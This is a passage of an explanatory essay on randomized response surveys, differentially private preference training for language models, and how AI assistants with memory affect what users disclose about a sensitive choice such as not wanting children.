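Later online experiments were much less encouraging. Coutts and Jann (2008), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,075 members of a German survey panel to direct questions, a list experiment or one of five forced-response versions. In four of these versions, respondents tossed their own coin or used digits from banknotes or telephone numbers. In the fifth, they used an on-screen "Toss Coin" button. The table gives the estimates for four of the six questions.

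| Behaviour | Direct question | Forced response, all versions | Forced response, on-screen coin | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting, ever | 23.4% | 9.2% | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Marijuana, past month | 4.7% | −31.1% | −7.0% | 32.5% |
| Drink-driving, ever | 29.0% | 1.9% | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| Cheating on a partner, ever | 26.2% | 4.4% | 20.0% | 35.9% |

A rate can't be negative, so many respondents must have said "no" when the instructions told them to say "yes". In the coin version, if just one person in ten said "no" regardless of the coin, a true rate of 10% would be estimated as −1%. Coutts and Jann estimate that 36% of respondents told to give an automatic "yes" about marijuana said "no" instead. The list estimates look possible, but their standard errors were 9 to 11 points.

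Between 80% and 93% of respondents, depending on the version, said they had completely understood the instructions, but only 15% to 22% believed that randomized response guaranteed their anonymity, compared with 29% for the list. The randomized questions also took longer, typically between 97 and 175 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the direct questions. With some versions, more than 5% of people answered none of the sensitive questions, while everyone assigned to direct questions answered at least one.

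The on-screen coin was the least trusted version, yet its estimates seemed the least distorted. Coutts and Jann suggest that people may have followed the instructions because they thought the website could be recording the coin tosses. If an assistant supplied the coin, users might likewise comply because they felt watched, even though the method is supposed to remove that feeling.

People may disobey the coin's instruction even if they have nothing to hide. Someone who has never used marijuana may worry that a "yes" required by the coin will be taken as a confession. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing that this worry can make randomized response less accurate than a direct question. Several experiments produced lower estimates than direct questions did, and some produced negative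 estimates. The effect disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it that way. A simple change designed to ease the worry reduced the problem.

The same worry could explain why randomized response has produced impossible estimates of voter turnout. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010), in *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, expected the method to lower reported turnout, since non-voters could admit it without anyone knowing. In a national telephone survey, 72% of Americans said they had voted when asked directly, but randomized response gave an estimate of 112%. In one online survey, the figures were 60% and 102%. That survey told people whose coin landed tails to select "no", and some who had voted may have been unwilling to say they hadn't.

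Confusion is a less likely explanation, because the results were most implausible among the best-educated respondents in that survey, whose estimated turnout was 130%. Holbrook and Krosnick suspect that randomized response raises reports of any attribute, good or bad. If so, the higher estimates in earlier studies of embarrassing behaviour may also have been errors.

### When innocent people count as guilty

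Studies that include only people known to have done something embarrassing can't detect false positives, because every "yes" is correct, even if the person chose it at random. For this reason, the six studies that Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined could measure only false negatives. To find false positives, researchers also need to include people who haven't done the embarrassing thing.

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann created a suitable group by giving people a chance to cheat. They recruited 6,505 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 6,152 of them. Participants rolled a digital die and could win $2. In one game, they won by rolling a six, and the website recorded the roll. In the other, they privately predicted the number and then said whether they had been right, so nobody could catch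 them cheating.

The researchers could still estimate how many people cheated in the second game, because only one prediction in six should be correct. Roughly 42% of players claimed to have won, which implies that about 25% cheated. About 5% cheated in the game with recorded rolls. The researchers then asked participants whether they had reported honestly, using a direct question, forced response, unrelated question or the crosswise model.

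When cheating was undetectable, only 10% of cheaters admitted it if asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated-question method reached 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The crosswise model reached 28%, but it also classified 11% of honest players as cheaters. Its estimate of the overall cheating rate came closest to the truth partly because these false positives offset the cheaters who still lied.

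When the website had recorded the rolls, the direct question did best, and about 70% of cheaters admitted cheating. The crosswise model again counted 12% of honest players as cheaters and overestimated the cheating rate by about 8 points. Höglinger and Jann suggest that methods for hiding answers can also make lying safer, because someone who expected to be caught lying to a direct question could lie without risk when asked indirectly.

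Random answers have a predictable effect on the crosswise model. Someone who picks "same" or "different" by chance adds 50% to the average estimate, whatever their true answer. If a share r of people do this and everyone else is honest:

estimate = (1 − r) × true rate + r × 50%

If random answering were the only source of error, a false positive rate of 11% would mean that about 22% of honest players answered at random. If the same share of cheaters answered at random, this would account for about half of the rise in admissions from 10% to 28%. Some cheaters probably did become more honest, but fewer than the raw figures suggest.

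Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, tested for false positives by asking 2,607 German students and 3,203 Swiss adults about things that almost nobody has experienced, such as Chagas disease (a tropical infection) and receiving a donated organ. The crosswise model produced estimates of up to 15% for traits whose true rate was practically zero. Some respondents rushed through the survey, and some of the harmless questions didn't have the expected share of "yes" answers.

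List experiments did better in that study, with an average estimate not significantly different from zero, but other results for lists are worse. Wolter and Diekmann cite a study in which a list experiment implied that 12% of respondents had been invited to dinner by Singapore's prime minister. In another study, in New Zealand and London, lists failed to make non-voters more honest and made more voters look like non-voters. The Ugandan tax study also found more false positives with a list than with a direct question. The harm may depend on the items and respondents, so a good result with one list is weak evidence that another will work.

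Reviewers disagree about whether the crosswise model is useful. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021) reviewed 45 studies in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* and judged the model superior to direct questions. However, 39 of the studies relied on the assumption that a higher estimate was a better one, and only eight assessed what happened when people failed to follow the instructions.

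Sagoe and colleagues also found that the crosswise model's advantage grew with the sensitivity of the question. They measured sensitivity by how far the direct estimate was from 50%, reasoning that people who differ from most others have more to hide. Random answers would produce the same pattern, because they pull crosswise estimates towards 50%. They would also produce little difference between the methods when the direct estimate was already near 50%, as the review found.

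Schnell and Thomas (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, were more doubtful. Across 141 questions from 33 publications, crosswise estimates averaged 4.88 points higher than direct ones, and the difference was smaller in general populations than among highly educated groups such as students. If one person in ten answered at random, the estimate for a rare trait would rise by about 5 points, so an average difference of this size could occur without anyone answering more honestly.

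A developer who wants a group estimate should start with a private direct question and switch to an indirect method only with good reason to expect a large bias. Adding a question with a known answer, as Wolter and Diekmann did, would also help. If the method suggests that 8% of users have had Chagas disease when the true figure is known to be close to zero, the developer shouldn't trust its estimate of how many want no children.

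### Why the method cannot serve one user

Even if everyone followed the instructions perfectly, an assistant could do little with one person's randomized answer. Take the earlier example, in which 10% of 1,000 users want no children and the spinner says "truth" 75% of the time. About 300 users say "yes". Of these, 75 want no children and answered truthfully, while the other 225 had a spinner that told them to say the opposite. A "yes" therefore makes it only 25% likely that a user wants no children:

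chance after a yes = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) = 0.075 / 0.30 = 25%

If the assistant removed school fees from the plan of everyone who said "yes", it would be wrong about three out of four of them. If 20% of users wanted to remain childless, which is closer to Neal and Neal's estimate for American adults, 43% of those who said "yes" would want to, so the assistant would still be wrong more often than right. A "no" is more reliable, but mainly because most users don't want to remain childless anyway.

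Raising p makes each answer more useful and less private. The table shows this for a starting rate of 10%, along with the standard error of the group estimate for 1,000 users.

| Probability of "truth" (p) | Chance the user wants no children after "yes" | After "no" | Standard error of group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | No estimate possible |
| 0.6 | 14% | 7% | 7.8 points |
| 0.75 | 25% | 4% | 2.9 points |
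| 0.9 | 50% | 1% | 1.5 points |
| 0.99 | 92% | 0.1% | 1.0 points |

Random errors largely cancel out across 1,000 people but not for one user, so at p = 0.75 the developer can estimate the group's rate reasonably well while each user keeps plausible deniability. At p = 0.99, a "yes" would be reliable enough to act on with some confidence, but a parent who saw it could draw the same conclusion. Asking the user to spin repeatedly wouldn't help either, since the answers would gradually reveal the truth to anyone who could see them all.

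A count from a list is as ambiguous as a randomized response. The crosswise model, however, can reveal the answer to an assistant that remembers its users. In this method, the user says whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in February, are the same or different. If the user once asked for birthday present ideas for their mother in February, the assistant can work out the sensitive answer. The user would have revealed it while believing it was private.

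Adding noise to an answer also can't hide what the assistant does with it. Suppose a user wants two children, but the spinner lands on the instruction to say the opposite, so the assistant leaves out the cost of raising them. The user gets the wrong plan because they followed the instructions. If the assistant instead asks the user to confirm the change, it is asking the sensitive question directly, and the spinner no longer hides the answer.

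A private, direct question about including child-related costs would be more useful than a randomized one, as long as the user controls who can see the conversation and the plan. Developers can keep randomized questions for separate surveys of many users, where nobody's plan depends on a single answer.

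## Learning from many users through deliberately noisy preference data

Deliberate noise suits a system that learns from many users better than an assistant with one user, because the system needs only the overall pattern in people's answers. Software can also add the noise after someone has answered, which avoids the main practical problem with randomized response in surveys, where people have to toss a coin or give a false answer when told to. But the noise doesn't remove people's reasons for hiding a preference, and users usually have to trust the developer's claim that noise is added.

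### How choices become scores

Most of these systems learn from pairwise choices. A developer might show many users two versions of a twenty-year plan, one that budgets for children and one that doesn't, and record which version each user prefers. The system gives each plan a score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

chance of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

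The chance that a user chooses one plan over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each plan has a 50% chance. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as likely as possible. If 80% of users prefer the plan with child-related costs, the best-fitting lead is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20. Real systems calculate scores from each plan's text, so choices about thousands of pairs also help them score a plan that nobody has rated.

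The developer then trains a language model to produce higher-scoring responses without moving too far from its original behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the choices without a separate scoring model. If everybody shares one set of scores, both methods treat the 20% who chose the other plan as random variation, so the default plan will suit the majority.

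A record of someone's choices can reveal as much as their answers to direct questions. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that choices between responses on political or ethical subjects could expose a person to harassment or discrimination at work.

### Epsilon and the chance of a true report

To protect a choice, software can report it truthfully with probability p and report the opposite the rest of the time, which is Warner's spinner in another form. Local differential privacy limits how much such a report can reveal. For every possible report and any two true answers, it requires that:

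chance of the report given one answer ≤ e^epsilon × chance of the same report given the other

At an epsilon of 0, both answers are equally likely to produce the report, so it reveals nothing. Higher values allow it to reveal more. With two options, a report of "A" has probability p if the user chose A and 1 − p if the user chose B. The ratio between these is the most the report can reveal, so the developer sets it equal to the limit:

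p / (1 − p) = e^epsilon

Solving for p gives the chance of a true report:

p = e^epsilon / (1 + e^epsilon)

The same formula covers yes-or-no questions such as "Is it true that you want no children?" Jiang and colleagues prove that, under this limit, a report can multiply or divide a guesser's odds for an answer by at most e^epsilon. At an epsilon of 1.1, this factor is about three, which is why a "yes" in the earlier spinner example raised the chance from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 25% (odds of 3 to 9).

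The last column of the table uses a formula from *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) to calculate how many unflipped choices would be as informative as a set of flipped ones.

| Epsilon | Chance of a true report | Chance the user wants no children after one "yes" (10% before) | Unflipped choices that 1,000 reports are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
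| 0.1 | 52.5% | 11% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% | 60 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 25% | 250 |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 580 |
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 930 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 1,000 |

A developer who advertises "differential privacy" without giving epsilon tells users very little, because a report at an epsilon of 0.5 barely changes what anyone could guess about a user's answer, while a report at 9 is practically the original answer.

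### Correcting for the flips

Randomly flipping some choices makes preferences look weaker than they are. If 80% of users prefer the plan with child-related costs and each choice is reported unchanged with probability p = 0.75, only about 65% of the reports will favour that plan. A system that didn't correct for the flips would estimate the log-odds of preferring it as 0.62 instead of 1.39.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, undo this by what they call shifting and scaling, which applies Warner's correction to each report. If the system codes a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, it replaces each report with:

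corrected value = (report − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.75, a report of 1 becomes 1.5 and a report of 0 becomes −0.5. Neither value is a possible choice, but the average is right. Someone who chose A produces 1.5 three-quarters of the time and −0.5 the rest, which averages 1, and someone who chose B averages 0. Each choice appears in the standard training formula only as a multiplier, so using the corrected values makes the formula right on average too.

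Wu and colleagues instead leave the reports alone and build the flips into the system's predictions. The system expects a report of A from users who chose A and kept their answer, and from users who chose B and had it flipped:

chance of reporting A = p × chance of choosing A + (1 − p) × chance of choosing B

Zhou and colleagues tested their correction on 1,697 artificial financial questions, each with a risky and a cautious response. They trained GPT2-large, a small, old language model, to prefer caution. Another model acted as judge, comparing GPT2-large's responses from before and after this training. At an epsilon of 0.5, the judge preferred the responses given after training 65.8% of the time with the correction and 60.4% without it. At 0.1, the figures were 59.0% and 55.4%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the experiment supports the correction but does not measure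 its benefit precisely.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan had already corrected preference data in this way in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023), using a training formula that removed the bias from flipped choices. They also compared local privacy, where the learner sees only flipped choices, with central privacy, where it sees the originals and adds noise to what it learns. They proved that the extra error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices under local privacy, and to the number itself under central privacy. With 100 times as much data, the first falls to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. They mainly studied how accurately a system could estimate scores, and the 2025 papers extended the analysis to how well a system performs after training on those scores.

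### What privacy costs in data

Wu and colleagues prove that flipping reduces the effective number of choices from n to:

((e^epsilon − 1) / (e^epsilon + 1))² × n

They also prove a matching lower bound, so under strong privacy no method that uses only flipped choices can learn at a fundamentally faster rate. To learn more accurately, developers can collect more choices or accept a higher epsilon. The proofs assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

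Wu and colleagues flipped 38,821 choices from a public dataset and used them to train a small Llama model with about a billion parameters. They measured how often its responses won a comparison on held-out questions.

| Training | Win rate | Unflipped choices the data were worth |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.8% | None used |
| Epsilon 0.1 | 53.0% | 97 |
| Epsilon 0.5 | 55.4% | 2,300 |
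| Epsilon 2 | 60.7% | 22,500 |
| Direct preference optimization, no privacy | 70.4% | 38,821 |

The last column, calculated from their formula, explains why training at an epsilon of 0.1 achieved nothing. Privacy may not account for the whole gap between 60.7% and 70.4%, because the private systems also used a more cautious training method.

Jiang and colleagues used a larger dataset of about 161,000 dialogues and came much closer to the results of ordinary training. At an epsilon of 1, their three-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 63.6% of held-out pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 64.8% without privacy protection. At an epsilon of 0.5, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 65.2%, compared with 55.5% when training did not correct for the flips. They also tried to recover people's choices from the trained models. Ordinary training gave the attacker an extra advantage of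 7 to 10 percentage points on the choices used in training, while their private method kept it below one point.

Their method leaves the recorded choices unchanged and randomly changes how far and in which direction each one moves the model during training. The company training the model therefore has to hold the original choices, but this seems mathematically unnecessary. For a single pass through the data, the method produces exactly the same updates as flipping each choice once and applying Zhou and colleagues' correction, so a developer could flip the choices on users' own devices and expect the same accuracy.

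Both approaches protect the choice but not the surrounding text. A user who writes "we've decided not to have children, so help us plan" reveals that decision no matter which plan the software reports. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore treats the prompt, the responses and the choice as potentially sensitive. Most of the methods described here would suit standard prompts written by the developer better than users' own conversations.

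### The World Values Survey experiment

The experiments so far used choices about chatbot responses, most of which were not especially personal. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) used the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and gender roles in more than 120 societies. The study is closer to the problem of sensitive preferences, but its privacy protection is weaker than the results might suggest.

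Qi and colleagues had a language model reword each of 94 survey questions 20 times. They split the results into 1,500 training examples and 380 test examples, keeping all versions of a question in the same set. They then trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, to predict a group's typical answer on the survey's scale. The training didn't use pairwise choices, so it didn't involve Bradley-Terry.

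They compared three ways of adding privacy:

- Randomized response first reduced the group's answers to their median, then sometimes replaced that median with another answer on the scale.
- The exponential mechanism picked the group's answer by chance, favouring answers that more respondents had given.
- DP-SGD left the answers alone, limited how much each example could change the model, and added noise to the changes.

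The table shows the lowest error each method achieved with Qwen. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and 1 means the prediction was at the opposite end of the scale from the correct answer.

| Method | Lowest error | Epsilon at that error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.092 | None |
| Randomized response | 0.089 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.129 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.145 | 513 |

Randomized response gave the most accurate predictions for most values of epsilon. Its lowest error was about a quarter of a step on a four-point scale. The exponential mechanism probably did worse because it favours the most common answer, which can be far from the middle when opinions are divided.

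The comparison with no privacy is less impressive, because randomized response changes almost nothing at high values of epsilon. With K possible answers, the chance of replacing the true one is:

(K − 1) / (e^epsilon + K − 1)

With four answers and an epsilon of 9, randomized response changes fewer than one label in 2,000, or on average less than one of the 1,500 in Qi and colleagues' training data. At an epsilon of 16, where randomized response did best, a change is about a thousand times less likely. Its small lead over training without privacy must come from something other than the noise, such as chance differences between runs. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each experiment only once.

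A second test, on opinion questions from many countries, is more informative about strong privacy. Qi and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers matched the distribution of people's answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. When trained with randomized response, it scored 0.748 at an epsilon of 1 and 0.836 at an epsilon of 5. At an epsilon of 1, randomized response changes about half the labels on a four-answer question, and the model still gained about 40% of the improvement it made without privacy. At 5, only about 2% of the labels change, and the model gained nearly all of the improvement.

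Even at a low epsilon, this version of randomized response would not hide respondents' answers from the organization that collected them, because it adds noise only after someone has gathered the original answers and calculated the median. The noise hides the group's median, not any one respondent's answer, from people who later examine the trained model. Respondents still get some informal protection, because one person rarely changes the median of a large group.

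The exponential mechanism also needs the original answers, but its epsilon limits the influence of one respondent's answer to one question. An epsilon of 5 therefore means something different under each method, and Qi and colleagues warn against treating equal values as equal protection. They also note that protecting all of a respondent's answers together multiplies epsilon by the number of questions. For the 75 questions used in training, an epsilon of 9 would become 675, which is too large to guarantee any privacy.

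The rewordings may weaken the guarantee further. Qi and colleagues describe randomizing each training example. If the labels for the 20 versions of a question were randomized separately, anyone who saw them could probably recover the original label by taking the most common one.

### When one user answers repeatedly

Privacy loss adds up in the same way when software randomizes one user's answer again and again. Suppose an assistant asks about children in five conversations and sends the developer a freshly randomized report each time, at an epsilon of 1.1. The total epsilon is 5 × 1.1 = 5.5. Each "yes" roughly triples the odds that the user wants no children, so someone who starts with a 10% estimate can update it as follows:

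| Reports of "yes" | Chance the user wants no children |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 96% |

Only about 24% of users who want no children would produce five yeses in a row. But four yeses and one no would still give an estimate of 75%, and more reports would make the pattern clearer.

The remedy is to randomize the answer once, store the noisy version and send that version every time. Repeated copies add no information, so epsilon stays at 1.1 and the estimate stays at 25% after a "yes". This also helps if a developer trains on the data more than once. Jiang and colleagues' method draws new noise on each pass, so three passes at an epsilon of 1 bring the total epsilon to 3, while three passes over stored, randomized choices keep it at 1.

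Storing one answer works less well when different questions reveal the same fact. A user might choose a plan without school fees, then a smaller home, then a pension that leaves nothing to descendants. The software would randomize each choice separately, but the randomized reports together could reveal that the user wants no children. Answers can also change. If an undecided user makes up their mind, the software must either keep an outdated report or randomize a new one and add to the privacy loss.

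Another approach is to set a total epsilon for each user and divide it among their answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show why this makes randomized response much less accurate. If a user with a total epsilon of 1 answers ten questions, each answer gets an epsilon of 0.1 and is barely better than a coin toss. By the formula for effective data, the ten reports together are worth about 12% as much as one report at an epsilon of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the error of this approach grows as each user answers more questions.

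An alternative method combines each user's answers during training and adds noise to the updates, so extra answers help again. But it requires the original answers. A developer who wants many answers per user must therefore either see those answers or learn much less from them, unless they can ask fewer, more important questions.

### Noise does not correct a false answer

All these corrections recover the answers that people gave to the software, whether or not they were true. Suppose that 20% of users want no children and 40% of them deny it, while everyone else is honest. The software then receives "yes" from 12% of users. With p = 0.75, the expected share of yeses after flipping is:

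0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 88% = 31%

The developer corrects for the flips:

(31% − 25%) / 0.5 = 12%

The calculation is correct, but the estimate is still 8 points too low. With 1,000 users, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so the developer may notice that the estimate is imprecise. With a million users, the standard error falls to about 0.09 points, but the estimate remains 8 points too low.

Zhou and colleagues reach the same conclusion for preference learning in general. Their limit on a system's error has one part that shrinks as the number of choices grows and another that depends on the share of false choices and doesn't shrink. They also find that false reports do more damage if they enter after the noise is added, because the correction magnifies them. In the example, 8% of all answers were false denials. If everyone had answered honestly but 8% of all reports had changed from "yes"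 to "no" after the flipping, the share of yeses would have been 27% instead of 35%, and the corrected estimate would have been 4%.

Survey respondents who ignore their coin cause this second kind of error. Software that flips answers automatically prevents it, although someone could still send fake reports or tamper with real ones. The software also can't flip an answer that a user never gave, so a blank stays visible unless "prefer not to say" is one of the randomized options.

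### Who controls the noise

A respondent who tosses their own coin can see that chance affected the reply and that nobody else saw the result. Even so, few people in the German survey experiment believed that randomized response guaranteed their anonymity. A user whose software adds the noise can check less. They choose a plan and see a message saying that the developer may receive the opposite choice. They can't see whether the software flipped their choice, whether the stated probability is correct, or whether the software also sent the original.

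If the flipping happens on the user's device, outside experts can inspect the program and the data it sends. If it happens on the company's servers, users must also trust the company to protect or delete their true choices. The two systems could use the same epsilon and produce equally accurate models, but a leak or a court order could expose the true choices only in the server-based system. For something as sensitive as an undisclosed wish not to have children, flipping on the device is much better, and the equivalence with the method of Jiang and colleagues suggests it need not make training less accurate.

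The effect of either arrangement on users' honesty depends on whether they believe in the protection, not on how strong it is. The experiments on private training didn't test this, because researchers added noise to existing or artificial data instead of telling people about the noise before they answered. A developer could test it by explaining the flips to a random half of users, then asking both groups a question whose answers it can check against records.

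Adding noise to the training data also does not change the original conversation, so anyone with access to that conversation can see the user's true choice, however small epsilon is.

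## What changes when an assistant remembers users and acts on their answers

Someone who answers "maybe one day" when a pollster asks whether they want children will probably never hear about it again. An assistant with memory keeps information about a user for later conversations, so it could use the same answer to add school fees to next month's budget, and bring it up a year later in a conversation about holidays.

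Most survey evidence comes from settings that share four conditions. A personalized assistant breaks all of them.

| Usual condition in surveys | With an assistant that remembers | What this means for the user who wants no children |
|---|---|---|
| One encounter | Conversations continue for months or years | The user must keep up a false answer, while a true one could resurface in front of a partner or colleague |
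| Fixed wording | The assistant adapts its questions to what it knows | A question can hint at the answer the assistant expects |
| No personal consequence | The answer changes the help the user gets | The user can choose an answer for its effect on the plan |
| Results describe groups | The answer belongs to one person's account | Anyone who opens the account may be able to read it |

Some surveys don't meet these conditions either. Panel surveys return to the same people for years, and the Ugandan business owners may have feared that an honest answer would reach the tax office. But unlike those owners, who gained nothing by telling the truth, an assistant's user can get a better plan by answering honestly.

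### Disclosure over repeated conversations

According to social penetration theory (Altman and Taylor, 1973), relationships develop as people discuss more subjects in more personal detail. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning et al., 2026) cites research in which people who answered increasingly personal questions grew closer than people who made small talk. If people treat assistants similarly, they will probably reveal more to one that remembers them than to one that doesn't.

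Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They analysed data from 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One randomly assigned group used a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, a second used one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third used one that received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

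In every group, participants rated their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the days passed, and memory did not significantly affect these ratings. The researchers also counted pieces of personal information in participants' messages. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in general and by a further 0.10 with memory. The five-day average was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without personalization, a difference just short of statistical significance.

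Memory may encourage slightly more disclosure, but this analysis was exploratory, and the chatbots with and without memory also had different instructions. After the first session, people using the memory version were already less willing to take its advice, although it had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues think the instructions may explain this. The instructions could also explain the difference in disclosure.

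They also suggest that people using the memory version may have shared more without feeling that their conversations were more intimate. The user in the example could mention a partner's age, a tiring weekend with a niece and a dislike of large houses without thinking of any of this as an answer about children.

A smaller study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at the feeling of being remembered. In it, 24 students talked to a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten days. From the second day, the agent opened each conversation by referring to the previous one. When students felt better remembered in one session, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing things in the next. But nobody used a version without memory, and students also felt better remembered after sessions they had enjoyed,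 so liking the agent may explain part of the link.

Of the 202 changes in the students' comfort from one session to the next, 32 were sharp rises and 18 were sharp falls. A user who declines to discuss children on Monday might therefore be willing on Friday. This is a reason to let the user return to the question, but an assistant that asked every day until they were in the right mood would be pressing them for an answer.

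Evidence from everyday use shows how much people reveal, but little about why. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who had requested their data under European privacy law, or through the site's equivalent process, and donated it. The analysis covered about 756,000 turns from January 2023 to October 2025, each made up of a user's message and the reply. GPT-4o labelled each turn by whether the user revealed personal data and whether they treated ChatGPT as an assistant, an adviser or a companion.

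Users revealed personal data in more than 35% of companion turns, compared with 18% to 20% of other turns. This difference doesn't show that a companionable manner makes people disclose more, because the topics may also matter. Companion conversations were mainly roleplay (43%) and mental health (24%). People talk about themselves when discussing their mental health, and some details in roleplay may belong to an invented character. GPT-4o's labels were also imperfect, matching human judgments 79% of the time for personal data and 72% for the user's relationship with ChatGPT.

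The share of participants who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% early in the period to over 90%. New models and voice features arrived during the same years, and people had more time to get used to ChatGPT, so the rise can't be attributed to memory. These three studies measured how much people revealed or how they felt about revealing it, but didn't check whether it was true.

### When an old answer comes back

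Kwok and colleagues tested how users' disclosures affect a model's later replies. A language model played the users, so the experiments show only how assistants behave. In one conversation, a simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about having panic attacks while working on a project, then moved on to schedules and requirements. When the user later mentioned needing to find the project's instructions, the assistant explained what to do if the search set off another panic attack.

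This was part of a wider pattern. The researchers compared conversations that became very personal with others that stayed on everyday facts. When the personal part ended, 38 combinations of model and behaviour differed significantly between the two kinds of conversation. After four more everyday messages, 30 still differed, but the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

All of this happened within single conversations. Memory could carry the effect into later ones, though a system that saves only short summaries might lose the detail.

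A reminder like this could expose the user in the example. Suppose they are planning a holiday with their partner on a shared screen, and the assistant recommends a small flat by the sea "since you aren't planning on children". The partner would learn something the user had told no one but the assistant. Developers could prevent this by storing the answer with the savings plan and letting the assistant use it only there. Memory that the assistant can use in every conversation is better suited to information the user doesn't mind others seeing, such as food allergies.

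### Answers chosen for their effect

A user who expects an assistant to act on an answer may choose the answer that gets them the best result. Asked about having children, they might say "maybe one day" to avoid a lecture about regretting the decision, to stop the assistant from raising the subject again, or to get a plan they can show their parents. Or they might want a larger home for other reasons and think that children will justify the cost. The advice about panic attacks shows that a disclosure can bring unrequested help, but Kwok and colleagues did not test whether real users would lie to avoid it.

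Users also have a new reason to be frank, because the assistant acts on their answers. A false answer to a survey doesn't affect the respondent, but a user who falsely tells the assistant they want children gets a budget that includes school fees, and may have to keep working around them.

A simple comparison shows how memory affects this choice. Honesty is worthwhile, in money terms, if:

gain from a better plan > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

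Suppose an accurate plan would save the user $2,000 a year for five years, or $10,000 in total, and the parents would withdraw a $30,000 deposit if they found out. If there is a 1% chance each month that they see the stored answer, the chance over five years is:

1 − 0.99^60 = 45%

The expected loss is then about $13,600, so the user does better by lying. If the assistant deletes the answer after a month, the expected loss falls to $300, and honesty is clearly better. This assumes that the parents don't infer the answer from the plan itself, as they might if they noticed that it had no child-related costs.

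Few people would do this calculation, and it leaves out things that money can't measure, such as a quarrel. But it shows that a developer can reduce the chance of exposure by storing information for less time and by offering a shareable version of the plan that includes only the house purchase.

Users also need an easy way to correct earlier answers. Someone who said "maybe one day" about having children in March may be ready to tell the truth in June, but a reply like "But you told me you might want children" could discourage them. Survey respondents' answers agreed slightly more often when related questions were adjacent, and a reminder of an earlier answer could similarly encourage a user to stick to it. The assistant could instead update the plan without mentioning the earlier answer.

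### Warmth and invented experience

People often respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own, which psychologists call reciprocity. In an experiment by Moon (2000), people also revealed more about themselves after a computer had disclosed something first. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and tests a much more elaborate version of the technique.

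The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss their careers with one of three chatbots, and analysed data from 170 of these people. One chatbot had no persona. Another could make brief remarks such as "I've felt that too". The third first asked about the person's main worry, then offered a choice of five invented characters who had been through something similar. A computer science student worried about finding work might talk to a "26-year-old graduate" who had struggled to get into AI research.

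The tailored character received the highest rapport ratings, especially for personal relevance and a sense of connection. Oh and colleagues also used a language model to find messages in which the person or the chatbot disclosed something deep. The table shows how often people made such disclosures immediately after different kinds of reply.

| Chatbot | After a deep disclosure by the chatbot | After any other reply |
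|---|---|---|
| No persona | Too few to estimate | 37.7% |
| Generic remarks | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Tailored character | 62.0% | 24.9% |

The gap between 62.0% and 24.9% is not clear evidence of strong reciprocity, because the experiment did not randomize when the character told its story. The character may have told it mostly when the conversation was already personal. After the character's other replies, people disclosed less than those who talked to the chatbot with no persona. By these figures, the character would have drawn more deep disclosures overall than that chatbot only if more than about 35% of its replies were deeply personal. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that an invented character improves rapport than that it makes people reveal more.

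Still, one obvious objection is that the technique extracts information by deceiving people about who is listening. When two friends exchange secrets, each has something to lose if the other talks. If one of the secrets is invented, only the user is at risk, even though the exchange feels fair to them. Participants in this experiment chose their character from a menu and probably knew it was fictional, but people can respond to a story they know is made up.

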